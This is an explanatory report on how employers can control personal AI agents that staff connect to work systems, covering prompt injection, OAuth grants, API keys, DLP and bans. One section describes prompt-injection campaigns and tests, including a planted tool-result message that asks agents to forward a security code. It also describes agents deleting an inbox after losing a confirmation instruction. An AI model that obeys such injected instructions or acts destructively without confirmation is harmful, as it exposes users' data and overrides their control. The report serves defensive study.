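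On October 22, another security company, Sublime Security, observed a campaign that added hidden instructions to ordinary invoice fraud. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000, mostly sent to financial controllers. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. A fake chain of earlier replies made the request look like part of a longer discussion. A person who opened the email saw only the fraudulent request, but an agent could also read the hidden instructions.

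These were real attacks, and they didn't depend on who owned the agent. A fraudster doesn't know whether a financial controller's mail goes through Copilot, Muse or no agent, and adding hidden text takes almost no effort. The campaigns show that criminals consider the method worth trying, but not that it makes them money.

The evidence on personal agents comes mainly from demonstrations. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that fell for phishing, apparently in a test by the security company Varonis. NebuSec's attack on Muse also started with content the agent read, in this case a web page. Other flaws in Muse, such as the exposed share links, did not require prompt injection.

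### How often attacks succeed

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures and, according to VentureBeat, separated its results by type of task when other vendors had not. The table gives results for several Anthropic models. "Safeguards" are Anthropic's extra checks around the model.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
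|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 1, 10 and 100 | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Using a computer through its screen | 1 and 200 | 17.8% and 78.6%; 57.1% at 200 with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Coding | Rate per attempt | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0%, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8 |

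The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The rows come from tests that used different attacks, so they aren't directly comparable. For example, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one restricted coding test, but that doesn't show it is safer than Opus 4.8, which faced a different attacker.

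Comparisons within one test do show progress. Anthropic lists resistance to injection among the largest safety gains in Opus 5. In a browser, no attack succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent would face, the true rate of successful attacks could still be as high as 2.3%, with 95% confidence. In coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, 0.41% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026).

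Progress has been uneven, though. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Anthropic says the later Fable 5.1 matched or improved on Fable 5 in every injection evaluation. Those evaluations include the protections in Anthropic's own products, which can send suspicious requests to an older model. An employee who connects a Claude model to OpenClaw may not get all of these protections.

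Tests by others have had worse results. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, attackers compromised an average of 19.6% of runs, as judged by an AI model. Newer models weren't consistently safer. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak model can score well because it fails to carry out the attacker's task, a problem that Reflection AI noticed with one model in its own tests.

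A review of 100 agents already in use found that only 11% withstood a single hostile document, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026). This figure is a percentage of products, so it can't be compared with the success rate of individual attacks. But it suggests that the best vendors' results aren't typical of the agents people use.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) shows that the success of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting. When models from OpenAI's GPT-6 generation controlled robot arms, 82% to 91% of the injection attacks worked, including some hidden in emails. An office agent is a very different system, but the result suggests that a low attack success rate in browsing or coding may not carry over to a tool that nobody has tested.

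### The same message, eleven models

Many personal agents let the employee choose the model, and Reflection AI's tests show how much that choice can matter. In November 2026 the company compared its own model, Beam, with ten other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All eleven used the same agent software to do simulated everyday tasks.

The researchers planted one message in a tool result, such as the body of an email. The message was written as if it came from the user and asked the agent to do another task first, such as forwarding a security code to an outside address. The researchers used the same message for every model, and attacked each model in 949 runs on one set of tasks and 560 on another.

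Inkling 1T obeyed the message in 43.4% of runs on the first set and 45.4% on the second, Beam obeyed it in 3.1% and 3.6%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. Two employees using OpenClaw could therefore face very different risks from the same email, so an employer that finds OpenClaw on a laptop still has to ask which model it uses.

Reflection AI then added its rule against taking instructions from tool results. Inkling's rates fell to 1.1% and 4.6%, and Beam's fell to 0.3% and 0%. Most models completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. This is a large improvement from a few sentences, although another model, GPT-OSS-120B, still followed injected instructions in 11.6% of runs on the second set.

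However, the planted message never changed, and a real attacker can rewrite a message that fails. Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan, whose automated attacker adjusts its approach over up to 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan ran 85 recorded tasks from coding and personal agents in its own software or in OpenClaw. Individual attempts against Beam rarely worked, but repeated attempts could still succeed in most scenarios. The comparison with other models is less certain because Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Claude.

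### What repeated attempts add up to

If each prompt injection attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, it is about 10%. A 1% success rate can therefore be a serious risk. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic described a result at that level as a meaningful risk.

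The number of attempts on a single mailbox depends on how often hostile email gets through. If the finance employee's agent reads one such email a week, and each has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 41%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the yearly figure is about 5%.

Real prompt injection attempts aren't independent of each other. If they were, a 4.7% chance per attempt against Opus 4.5 would give a 99% chance of at least one success within 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%. The gap is even wider for Opus 4.6. Its measured rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, which independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would have passed after eight.

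Such gaps arise when some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios are impossible to break and each attempt on the rest has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate per attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken only about 43% of them. An employer may therefore find that some agents resist attacks indefinitely while others, doing different work, fail quickly.

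Other kinds of dependence between attempts help the attacker. Someone who learns from each failure should do better on the next try. Muse and OpenClaw are open to anyone, so an attacker can test messages on a private copy until one works and only then send it to a company. The employer would see one email and not know how many attempts came before it.

Failures can also occur together. If 1,000 people's agents read the same email and each has a 1% chance of obeying the malicious instructions in it, ten will obey on average. But if they all use the same product and model, a message that works on one is likely to work on many others, so the number could be zero or several hundred.

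*AgentCanary* (2026) notes that an attacker needs to plant malicious instructions in a shared web page or document only once, and each agent that reads it later may trigger them again. If 20 employees' agents each check the same supplier page once every working day, the attack has 100 chances to work in a five-day week.

### Which defences work on an agent the employer doesn't own

Most defences against injection sit inside the agent, where the employer has no settings to change.

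| Defence | Vendor | Employee | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist | Yes | Can choose a more resistant agent or model | No |
| Isolating or filtering outside content | Yes | In a local agent, can add a warning or filter | Only for content that passes through its own systems, such as work email |
| Confirmation before actions | Builds the feature | Sets it and answers the requests | Can ask staff to use it, but can't enforce it |
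| Limits on outbound traffic | Yes, for a vendor-hosted agent | In a local agent, and partly through settings in others | For local agents on company devices, and for email sent from work accounts |

Training has clearly helped, as the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 shows. But it only lowers the chance that a model will follow instructions in a hostile message. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that injection may never be fully solved. Employees with a local agent have to keep its software and model up to date themselves, whereas a vendor can improve Muse or dots for everyone at once.

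The simplest way to **isolate outside content** is to mark the text so that the model can recognise it as untrusted. Microsoft calls its version "spotlighting" and combines it with a filter that looks for attacks, according to PYMNTS. In many of its products, Anthropic checks tool results before its model acts on them. In its coding agent, Claude Code, a second check then blocks potentially dangerous actions.

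Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both checks independently. If each check misses one attack in ten and the misses are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. But the misses may well be related, because a message that hides its purpose from the first check can also make the resulting action look harmless to the second. EchoLeak got past several of Microsoft's protections in a row.

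A stricter approach, called information flow control, uses fixed rules that don't depend on the model's judgement. The software labels each piece of text by its origin and confidentiality, and tracks the labels as the agent works. Once a stranger's email has entered the task, the software can block confidential data from being sent outside the company, regardless of the model's output. Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES that uses this approach.

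Such rules can also block useful work. The finance agent has to read customers' emails and write to customers about their debts, so a strict rule would stop the payment reminders as well as the theft. A better rule might let the agent write only to addresses already on the customer list, and only about that customer's invoices. For a personal agent, the vendor or the employee would have to set up this rule, and both may lack a usable copy of the company's customer list.

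**Requiring confirmation before an agent acts** gives the employee a chance to stop an attack. The software needs to enforce this, since a model may not ask on its own. In the robot-arm tests, no model asked for confirmation before acting, and Summer Yue's agents deleted her inbox after losing an instruction to ask first.

An approval request also has to contain enough information for a sensible decision. Most people would stop at "Send 14 messages about bank details to an address you have never used", but a request to open a web page looks harmless even if the page's address contains stolen text. Too many requests lead to careless approvals, as Meta's executives warned, and Claude Code now uses its automatic checks by default. That may be safer than relying on a tired employee's approval, but it leaves the decision to the vendor's software, which doesn't account for the company's rules.

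**Limits on outbound traffic** can prevent data theft even after the model has obeyed the attacker. For a local agent on a company laptop, the employer can block connections to unfamiliar sites. But the agent still has to contact its model's vendor, and an attacker might send data through a service the company allows, such as a file-sharing site. A vendor-hosted agent sends its requests from the vendor's computers, so the company's firewall can't block them. The employer can check email the agent sends from a work account, but not email it sends from a private account or text it enters on a website.

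Apart from narrowing the agent's access, the employer's most useful defence may be the filter on incoming work email. Barracuda and Sublime Security sell such filters, which is presumably how they came across the October campaigns. A filter can remove a hostile message before any agent reads it, including agents the employer hasn't found. Invisible text is a fairly good warning sign because honest senders have few reasons to hide instructions to software. But the filter doesn't cover web pages or the employee's private email, and it will miss some messages with no hidden text, such as a plausible request to update a supplier's bank details.

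## Restricting access at the company's own systems

An employer can't change the settings of an agent it doesn't own, but it can decide what its own systems accept. If the company's mail service rejects Muse's access token, Muse can't use that token to read the mailbox, regardless of what the employee or a hostile email tells it to do. This kind of restriction works even if the agent is unreliable.

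Each restriction covers only some of the ways an agent can reach company systems. A sensible first step for an administrator is to require approval of OAuth grants, which takes only a change of settings and covers vendor-hosted agents on any computer. Measures that need software on every laptop can come later.

### Approval before a grant works

By default, staff with Google Workspace accounts can give any outside app access to their data, as Harshawat notes in *Restrict App Access in Google Workspace*. An administrator can mark services such as Gmail and Drive as restricted, so that only apps the administrator has marked as trusted can reach them. An employee who tries to connect Muse to the work mailbox then sees a refusal message, which the company can write itself, for instance to explain where to ask for approval. Google says that apps staff connected earlier also stop working if they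 aren't marked as trusted, and that it revokes these apps' tokens.

An administrator can go further and block every app the company hasn't reviewed. The strictest version of this setting also stops staff from using their Google accounts to log in to outside websites. A milder version allows apps that ask only for sign-in details such as an email address.

Microsoft has moved its default towards administrator approval in stages. In June 2025 it announced that, by default, staff would no longer be able to approve outside apps' access to files and SharePoint sites. It added mail, calendars and Teams chats that autumn (Microsoft, *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs*, 2025), and contacts and tasks from June 2026 (Microsoft, *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs*, 2026). The default applies to companies that let Microsoft manage their consent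 settings, while those with their own policy keep it, however permissive it is.

Unlike Google's restriction, Microsoft's changes did not revoke existing permissions. Muse, dots and Grok Bot all came out after November 2025, so at a company that has used Microsoft's default throughout, no employee could have given Muse new permission to read work mail without an administrator's approval. But an employee who connected ChatGPT to Outlook before then may still have that connection, and if a dot can use it, the new default won't prevent that.

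The default has other gaps. As of March 2026, Microsoft's list of permissions that need an administrator's approval covered reading and changing mail but not Mail.Send, the permission to send email as the user, and the June additions don't include it either. An employee may therefore still be able to let an agent send company email, though an agent that also asks to read the mailbox would need an administrator's approval. Staff can also approve six popular mail programs themselves, including Apple Mail and Thunderbird. A local agent could then read messages that one of these programs has saved on the laptop, without needing its own permission to access the mailbox.

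Requiring approval helps only if reviewers reject some requests. Microsoft automatically sends risky-looking consent requests to an administrator, which its *Implement and configure consent settings* presents as protection against malicious apps. Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee connect Context.ai's office suite with broad permissions. The suite was a real company's genuine product, so a check for malicious apps might well have passed it. A reviewer would have had to consider how much damage a thief could do with the app's access token.

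### Narrower scopes

A company can block some kinds of access and allow others. For Gmail and Drive, Google lets administrators block a fixed list of high-risk scopes and let staff approve the rest. The list includes the scopes for reading or editing the whole Drive but not the scope for files the user picks, so the finance employee could still give an agent the one spreadsheet of late payers.

The list covers most of what an agent would do with mail, including reading, sending and even viewing only metadata such as sender and date. An agent that sends payment reminders by email therefore needs the administrator to mark it as trusted. Marking it as trusted lifts the restriction on every Workspace service at once. If the administrator trusts Muse so that it can use Gmail, the employee can also give it access to all of Drive.

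The Drive list includes the scope for Google Docs but not the separate scope for Google Sheets. An administrator mainly worried about spreadsheets should therefore use a trial account to test whether the setting covers them.

Microsoft's system allows finer rules than Google's three labels of trusted, limited and blocked, but they take more work to write and maintain. An administrator can write a consent policy that combines conditions, such as which permissions the app requests and whether Microsoft has verified its publisher, and assign it to particular groups. The finance team could have different rules from the engineers, for example.

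### Expiry and review of old grants

Access grants accumulate, so someone has to review them. Google's console lists every outside app that has used company data, along with the services it requested and its number of users, and an administrator can download the list as a spreadsheet. New grants typically appear after 24 to 48 hours. Apps with one user and access to a whole mailbox are good ones to review first.

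After revoking an app's token, the administrator also has to block the app, because the user can otherwise grant it access again, according to 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace*.

The longer the interval between reviews, the longer a forgotten grant lasts. With a review every 90 days, a grant that became unnecessary at a random moment would last another 45 days on average. Some events call for action before the next review. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises replacing an agent's credentials immediately when it behaves oddly or when someone discloses a security flaw. By that standard, an employer whose staff had connected Muse had reason to revoke Muse's tokens in September 2026 and again in November.

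### Control over API keys

These consent settings don't stop an employee from pasting an API key into an agent. The employer has to limit keys in each business system separately. Some systems let administrators choose who can create keys, set an expiry date or make a key read-only. Some can also be set to accept a key only from listed network addresses. The address limit is especially useful against vendor-hosted agents. A request from Muse, for example, comes from Meta's computers, so it would fail even with a valid key.

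IMDA recommends replacing keys regularly. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen key, but it doesn't remove the agent, because the employee can paste in the new one just as easily. Since every system needs its own settings, an employer would do best to start with the two or three systems that hold the most sensitive data.

### Sign-in from managed devices only

Many companies route logins to their business systems through a single sign-in service, which can check the device as well as the person. Typically, the company installs a certificate or a management program on each laptop it owns. When someone logs in, the service checks for proof that the company manages the device. If there is none, it blocks the login, even if the password and second factor are correct. Microsoft calls its version Conditional Access, and Google calls its version Context-Aware Access.

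Requiring a company certificate on any device that signs in is the strongest measure against an agent that signs in from a vendor's cloud browser. The employee can give the agent a password and approve the second factor, but can't easily install the certificate on the vendor's computer.

The check works only for systems that use the company's sign-in service, so it doesn't protect a payroll site with its own password. It also does little about OAuth grants, because the employee clicks "Allow" on a managed laptop, which passes the check, and the vendor's server then uses the tokens. The check can't distinguish an employee from an agent running on the same approved laptop.

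### Limits on vendor accounts

A company that pays for ChatGPT or Claude may want to stop staff from using private accounts with the same vendor at work. Blocking the website would block the company's accounts too. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a way around this:

1. The company's proxy, a server that handles its outgoing web traffic, decrypts each request to the vendor.
2. The proxy adds a line with the identification numbers of the accounts the company allows, then encrypts the request again and sends it on.
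3. The vendor compares the user's account with the list and refuses any that isn't on it.

Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* covers the Claude website, the desktop app, API keys and OAuth tokens. If an employee runs OpenClaw with a personal Claude API key on an office network with these restrictions, Anthropic rejects its requests, and the agent has no model to choose its next step. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes controls for ChatGPT's own site but doesn't mention API keys, so OpenClaw might still work with a personal OpenAI key.

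People can use ChatGPT without logging in, so the company has to block that separately. ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps reject the proxy's certificate unless the company has prepared the device, so the control covers these apps only on managed devices. The company could block the apps' connections instead, but that would also shut out staff with company accounts.

Vendors offer the feature only to their business customers. Anthropic, for example, requires an Enterprise plan or an organisation account on its developer platform. A company without a Claude contract would have to block Claude altogether. Microsoft's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) lists other services that accept such a line, including Google Workspace, GitHub, Slack and Dropbox. It doesn't list Muse, but the page dates from a week before Muse launched.

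For vendor-hosted agents, the measure blocks the employee's connection to the vendor but leaves the agent's connection to company data open. Anthropic notes that the restriction applies only to traffic that passes through the proxy. A private dot with access to the work mailbox reads it from OpenAI's computers, so it can keep reading the mail even when its owner can't open the dot at the office. The owner can also still send it instructions from a phone on a mobile network.

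### Application control and DLP on the laptop

Application control lets a laptop run only the programs the company has approved. The administrator identifies each program by its publisher's digital signature or a fingerprint of the file. If an employee downloads Muse's Mac app or an unapproved browser, it won't start. Similarly, a list of approved browser extensions can keep out agents that work in the employee's open tabs.

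Scripts are harder to control. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, a common programming tool. A company that allows Node.js for its developers may unintentionally allow OpenClaw on their laptops too, unless it controls which scripts Node.js can run. Most finance staff don't need Node.js or Python, so the company can be stricter with them.

Data loss prevention (DLP) software usually searches outgoing data for patterns such as card numbers, for confidentiality labels, or for passages from known documents. It can stop a local agent from uploading a labelled contract. It's less likely to detect a sentence the agent wrote itself, such as "this customer is short of cash until March", because the sentence contains no such pattern or label and matches no known document.

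False alarms limit how strict the rules can be. Suppose staff and their software send 50,000 items out of the company each day, 50 of which contain confidential data. If the DLP software flags 90% of those 50 and 1% of the harmless items, it produces 45 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. Only about one alert in 12 is correct. Blocking every flagged item would stop about 500 legitimate ones a day, so companies may settle for a warning, which an agent could dismiss or never see.

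DLP on a laptop or an office network also misses data that travels directly from Google's servers to Meta's. Borah (2026) writes in *Shadow AI Agents* that security teams used their existing controls to respond to staff pasting data into chat windows, and argues that these controls weren't designed to govern agents. The technical point is sound, although Borah works for Akto, which sells security for agents, and gives no source for the claim that 47% of AI use at companies goes through personal accounts.

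### A separate identity for the agent

An agent that uses an employee's account can reach everything the employee can. National cybersecurity agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to keep a register of approved agents, tie each one to a limited role and refuse any agent or key that isn't in the register. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, which would rule out most uses of a finance mailbox.

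The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published similar interim guidance in August 2026. According to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), the centre calls for one identity per agent and a way to switch each agent off, and warns against relying on a model's built-in safety features. DIGIT reports that formal guidance will replace the interim version.

These documents are mainly for organisations that build or run agents, so an employer can't follow all of their advice for a personal agent. For example, it can't install a switch in Muse, but it can create a separate account in its own systems and let the employee connect Muse to that account instead of their own. For the payment reminders, the account would need its own mailbox, the spreadsheet of late payers and copies of customers' replies. Muse could then send reminders without access to the other 30,000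 messages. The company's logs would record Muse's actions under the account's name, and an administrator could close the account without locking out the employee.

This may be the best arrangement for an employer willing to tolerate a personal agent, since it needs no cooperation from Meta. It requires an extra software licence and some setup work. The employee also has to use the separate account, so the company should require approval before an agent gets access to an ordinary one. Any data the agent reads still goes to its vendor.

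Employees often install the agent OpenClaw themselves. Singapore's IMDA counted more than 400 reported vulnerabilities in it by late April 2026, over ten of them critical. IMDA's guidance advises people to keep OpenClaw off their main work or personal device if it holds sensitive data, and to run it on a separate machine under an account without administrator rights. A container or virtual machine on the same computer may not isolate the agent well enough, according to the guidance. All of the agent's outgoing traffic should pass through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) turns this advice into one list for individuals and a longer one for organisations. Both lists apply when an employee installs OpenClaw on a work laptop, because the employee chooses the agent's settings and the company controls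 the laptop and the network.

### Letting the company's sign-in system decide

With an ordinary OAuth grant, the employee approves the connection and the employer can at most block it. Several companies want the employer's sign-in system to decide instead. The identity company Okta introduced one such design in 2025 as Cross App Access. In outline, the employee logs in to the agent through the employer's sign-in system. When the agent needs the employee's mailbox, its vendor sends a request to that system rather than showing the employee a consent screen. If the employer's policy allows the connection, the system issues a signed statement, which the vendor exchanges for a token from the mail service. This lets an administrator set the rules for all such connections in one place.

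The design suits company-provided agents much better than personal ones. Someone who signed up for Muse with a private account didn't log in through the employer, so the employer's system has no session on which to base a decision. Support from Meta alone wouldn't change that, because the employee could keep using ordinary consent grants unless the company blocked them.

Employers can't yet count on standards for controlling agents to limit what a personal agent does after it connects. In May 2026, IMDA wrote that common protocols for giving agents fine-grained access were in development, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners described the relevant standards as immature.

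### Which measures cover which routes

The table compares the measures in typical conditions. "No effect" means that the measure alone won't stop or limit an agent on that route.

| Measure | OAuth grant | API key | Login in the vendor's cloud browser | Agent in the employee's own browser | Local agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of outside apps | Blocks new grants; old ones may survive | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks only new grants it asks for |
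| Narrower scopes | Limits what the agent can reach | Limits it, if the system offers restricted keys | No effect | No effect | Limits its grants and keys, but not access to local files |
| Expiry and review | Ends forgotten grants | Ends forgotten keys | Short sessions force a new login | Short sessions force a new login | Ends forgotten grants and keys |
| Limits on API keys | No effect | Blocks or restricts keys | No effect | No effect | Blocks or restricts its keys |
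| Managed devices only | Usually no effect | No effect | Blocks it for systems behind the company's sign-in service | Blocks it on private computers only | Blocks work logins on private computers only |
| Limits on vendor accounts | No effect once connected | No effect on a vendor-hosted agent | No effect once signed in | May block a private account on the company network | May cut off its model on the company network |
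| Application control | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks unapproved browsers and extensions | Blocks most programs, but perhaps not scripts |
| DLP | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Can catch recognisable data | Can catch recognisable data |
| Separate account for the agent | Limits what it can reach | Limits it, if the key belongs to that account | Limits what it can reach | Limits it only in a separate browser profile | Limits company accounts, but not access to local files |

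No single measure covers every route. App approval blocks new access grants and managed-device sign-in blocks logins from vendors' computers, so the two work well together. They still don't cover API keys or agents running on company laptops.

### Three cases

Suppose the finance employee installs OpenClaw, which runs locally, on a managed company laptop. Requiring a managed device for sign-in doesn't help, because the laptop is one. App approval doesn't help either if the agent only reads local files. Application control is the main defence. If OpenClaw gets through because the company allows Node.js, the proxy can still block its access to a private Claude account. The employee could then switch to another vendor's model, which the proxy would have to block separately, or to a model that runs on the laptop. The employer has several chances to stop this agent because it controls the laptop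 and, often, the network.

An employee might let a dot, a vendor-hosted agent, use their password to sign in to the payroll site from OpenAI's cloud browser, and approve the second factor on a phone. If the payroll site uses the company's sign-in service and accepts only managed devices, the login fails. If the site has its own password, the login succeeds, and laptop software, office proxies and app approval do not prevent it. To block it, the company would have to move payroll behind its sign-in service or ask the payroll provider whether it can restrict logins by network address.

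Exceptions for company-provided agents can reopen this route. Suppose a company also uses the managed version of Grok Bot, whose bots sign in from xAI's computers. An administrator might let them in by exempting xAI's network addresses from the device check. If private bots use the same addresses, an employee's own Grok Bot could get in too. The exemption should therefore apply only to separate accounts for the company's bots.

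If an employee reads work email in a browser on a home computer, an agent running on that computer can use the open session. The company's application control, laptop data loss prevention (DLP) and proxy don't cover that computer. Requiring managed devices would block the next login, but a session that is already open may last until it expires. The administrator should therefore end all current sessions when turning the rule on.

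If staff have to work from their own computers, the company's options are weaker. It can shorten login sessions so that an agent's overnight job fails unless the employee has logged in recently. It can also keep the data on a company machine that staff use through a remote desktop window. This prevents the agent from reading files directly, but an agent that works by looking at the screen and clicking could still use the window. Giving the employee a company laptop solves more of the problem, though it costs more.

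### Delays, broken tools and workarounds

Every approval rule needs someone to review the requests. If staff submit 20 a week and the reviewer can assess 15, 50 requests will be waiting after ten weeks, and a new one will take more than three weeks to reach the front. An employee who wanted help with this month's invoices will probably have found another way to get it by then.

Some companies have no process for employees to request an administrator's approval for an app. Microsoft warned customers in 2025 that staff would be unable to ask for approval unless the company set one up. With the process switched on, the employee sees an "Approval required" window and can explain why they need the app, according to Tenable's *Admin Consent Workflow for Applications Not Configured*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA requires this process in its Microsoft 365 rules for federal agencies.

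Restrictions can also break tools unrelated to agents. When an administrator restricts Gmail in Google Workspace, every untrusted app that uses it stops working, which may include the sales team's customer database or a tool that files receipts. Before changing the setting, the administrator should download the list of connected apps, find out who depends on each one, and mark the necessary ones as trusted.

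The most awkward drawback is that staff may move to routes the company can't easily monitor. An OAuth grant shows the company the app's name, its scopes and its user. If the company only blocks grants, an employee can still create an API key, let the agent sign in with a password, or forward work email to a private mailbox that the agent already reads. The company would then have less information than before, so it makes sense to restrict logins and automatic forwarding at the same time as grants.

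The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools".

### Evidence that the settings work

An administrator can easily check whether a setting blocks a particular connection by creating a trial account, trying to connect Muse to it by each route and seeing which attempts fail. IMDA advises testing controls by deliberately attempting what they should prevent. The test takes an afternoon and is worth repeating, since the agents and the defaults change often.

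It's much harder to find out whether the settings reduce the total amount of company data that reaches personal agents. The documentation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic explains how the controls work but gives no figures for leaks prevented. Chuvakin and Kaganovich (2025), in *Blocking shadow agents won't work. Here's a more secure way forward*, write that blocking generative AI has often increased the risk of shadow AI, and they presume that blocking is unlikely to be effective against agents either. They offer no data, and they work for Google Cloud, which sells AI agents to companies. The one Australian infrastructure operator that reported no shadow AI to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues credited early blocking, but that is a single manager's impression.

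Jazz Security's published monitoring data can't settle the question either. They show Muse spreading quickly almost a year after Microsoft tightened its default for mail, but the default may have worked perfectly at the companies that used it. Muse may have spread at other companies or gained access by other routes.

An employer could collect better evidence itself by counting OAuth grants to AI services, new API keys, automatic forwarding rules and logins from unfamiliar computers for a month before restricting the grants, and again afterwards. If grants fell from 60 to 5 while the other three stayed level, the restriction probably reduced the agents' access. A jump in new keys or unfamiliar logins would suggest that staff had found a way around the restriction.

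## Bans, company-provided agents and staff training

If an administrator blocks Muse without explaining why, staff have to guess whether the company objects to Muse, to all personal agents or only to their access to the mailbox. A written rule makes this clear and also covers ways of using agents that no setting blocks. An employer can ban personal agents from work, permit them on conditions or provide an agent of its own. Many will combine these, for example by providing an agent for most work and banning personal ones from payroll work.

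### From Samsung's chatbot ban to OpenClaw

Samsung allowed staff to use ChatGPT in 2023, before it tried a ban. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) reports that within about twenty days of being allowed to use it, three engineers had given the chatbot semiconductor source code, algorithms for detecting defects and the transcript of a confidential meeting.

Samsung then banned generative AI tools from its devices and networks. It called the ban temporary, and about six months later, in November 2023, it presented a replacement, its own model Gauss, which its staff were already using. It's unclear how many engineers kept using ChatGPT on their own phones in the meantime, so the episode doesn't show whether the ban worked.

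Some employers reacted to OpenClaw before anything had gone wrong. On January 26, 2026, as the program was becoming popular, the head of the internet company Massive warned staff to keep it off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. WIRED reported the warning in February, along with one from a Meta executive, who had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their usual work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

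Which agents such a rule covers depends on its wording. Massive's warning mentioned work accounts, so it would also apply to a vendor-hosted agent that an employee runs from a private phone, while a rule about work laptops would not.

OpenClaw was a natural candidate for a ban because users can set it up in so many ways that there is no typical version for an employer to review. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune that month that "the only rule is that it has no rules." Some of the companies in WIRED's report still gave staff a safe way to try it. The software company Valere first banned OpenClaw, then let its research team test it on an old computer. Dubrink, a Czech company, bought a separate machine with no connection to its systems or accounts.

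Governments have restricted AI tools too. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including large banks, had received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024, over concern that it could leak House data to unapproved cloud services. Like Samsung, the House kept the tool out until it had an arrangement it could accept. In September 2025 it announced that it would provide staff with a version of Copilot that had stronger data protection.

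### A model in which bans achieve little

Canale and Soulis write that prohibition alone doesn't solve the problem. Their evidence is the model by Bello and Hastings, in which a ban leaves the risk close to the baseline.

Bello and Hastings place employers on five levels by how many of seven kinds of technical control they use. These include data loss prevention (DLP), web traffic filters and limits on who can access which data. Their main score is a gap from 0 to 1, which represents the share of the protection in existing AI governance frameworks that an employer can't enforce on accounts its staff own.

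The researchers assume that an employer can enforce only a quarter of what the frameworks cover on paper, which gives a starting gap of 0.77. Technical controls then close part of it:

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of the seven controls in use)

The formula gives these results:

| Level | Controls in use | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
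| 4. Integrated | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimized | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

A ban scores the same as the baseline by definition, because Bello and Hastings' baseline, Level 1, is a ban without any technical controls.

Serious bans usually differ from Level 1. An employer that banned personal agents and enforced the ban with DLP, web filters and identity management would have three of the seven controls and a gap of 0.47. An employer that welcomed personal agents and had the same three controls would have the same gap, because the formula has no term for whether the employer permits the agents. The formula therefore can't be used to compare banning agents with permitting them.

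The researchers tested their assumptions by varying the one-quarter figure between 15% and 40%. A higher level always came out better, but they acknowledge that the model's structure guarantees this. They describe the model as directional rather than empirical and leave staff behaviour out of the numbers. Their work supports the narrower claim that a ban that exists only on paper adds no technical protection.

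Bello and Hastings also argue that a ban without a usable alternative tends to turn visible experiments into hidden use. This is plausible, and it fits the surveys in which many workers admit to hiding their use of AI. But they cite a review of research on AI in organisations, a study of productivity among customer-support staff and a paper on the theory of unofficial innovation. None of these compares similar companies with and without a ban, which is the evidence an employer would want.

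### When a ban is the better rule

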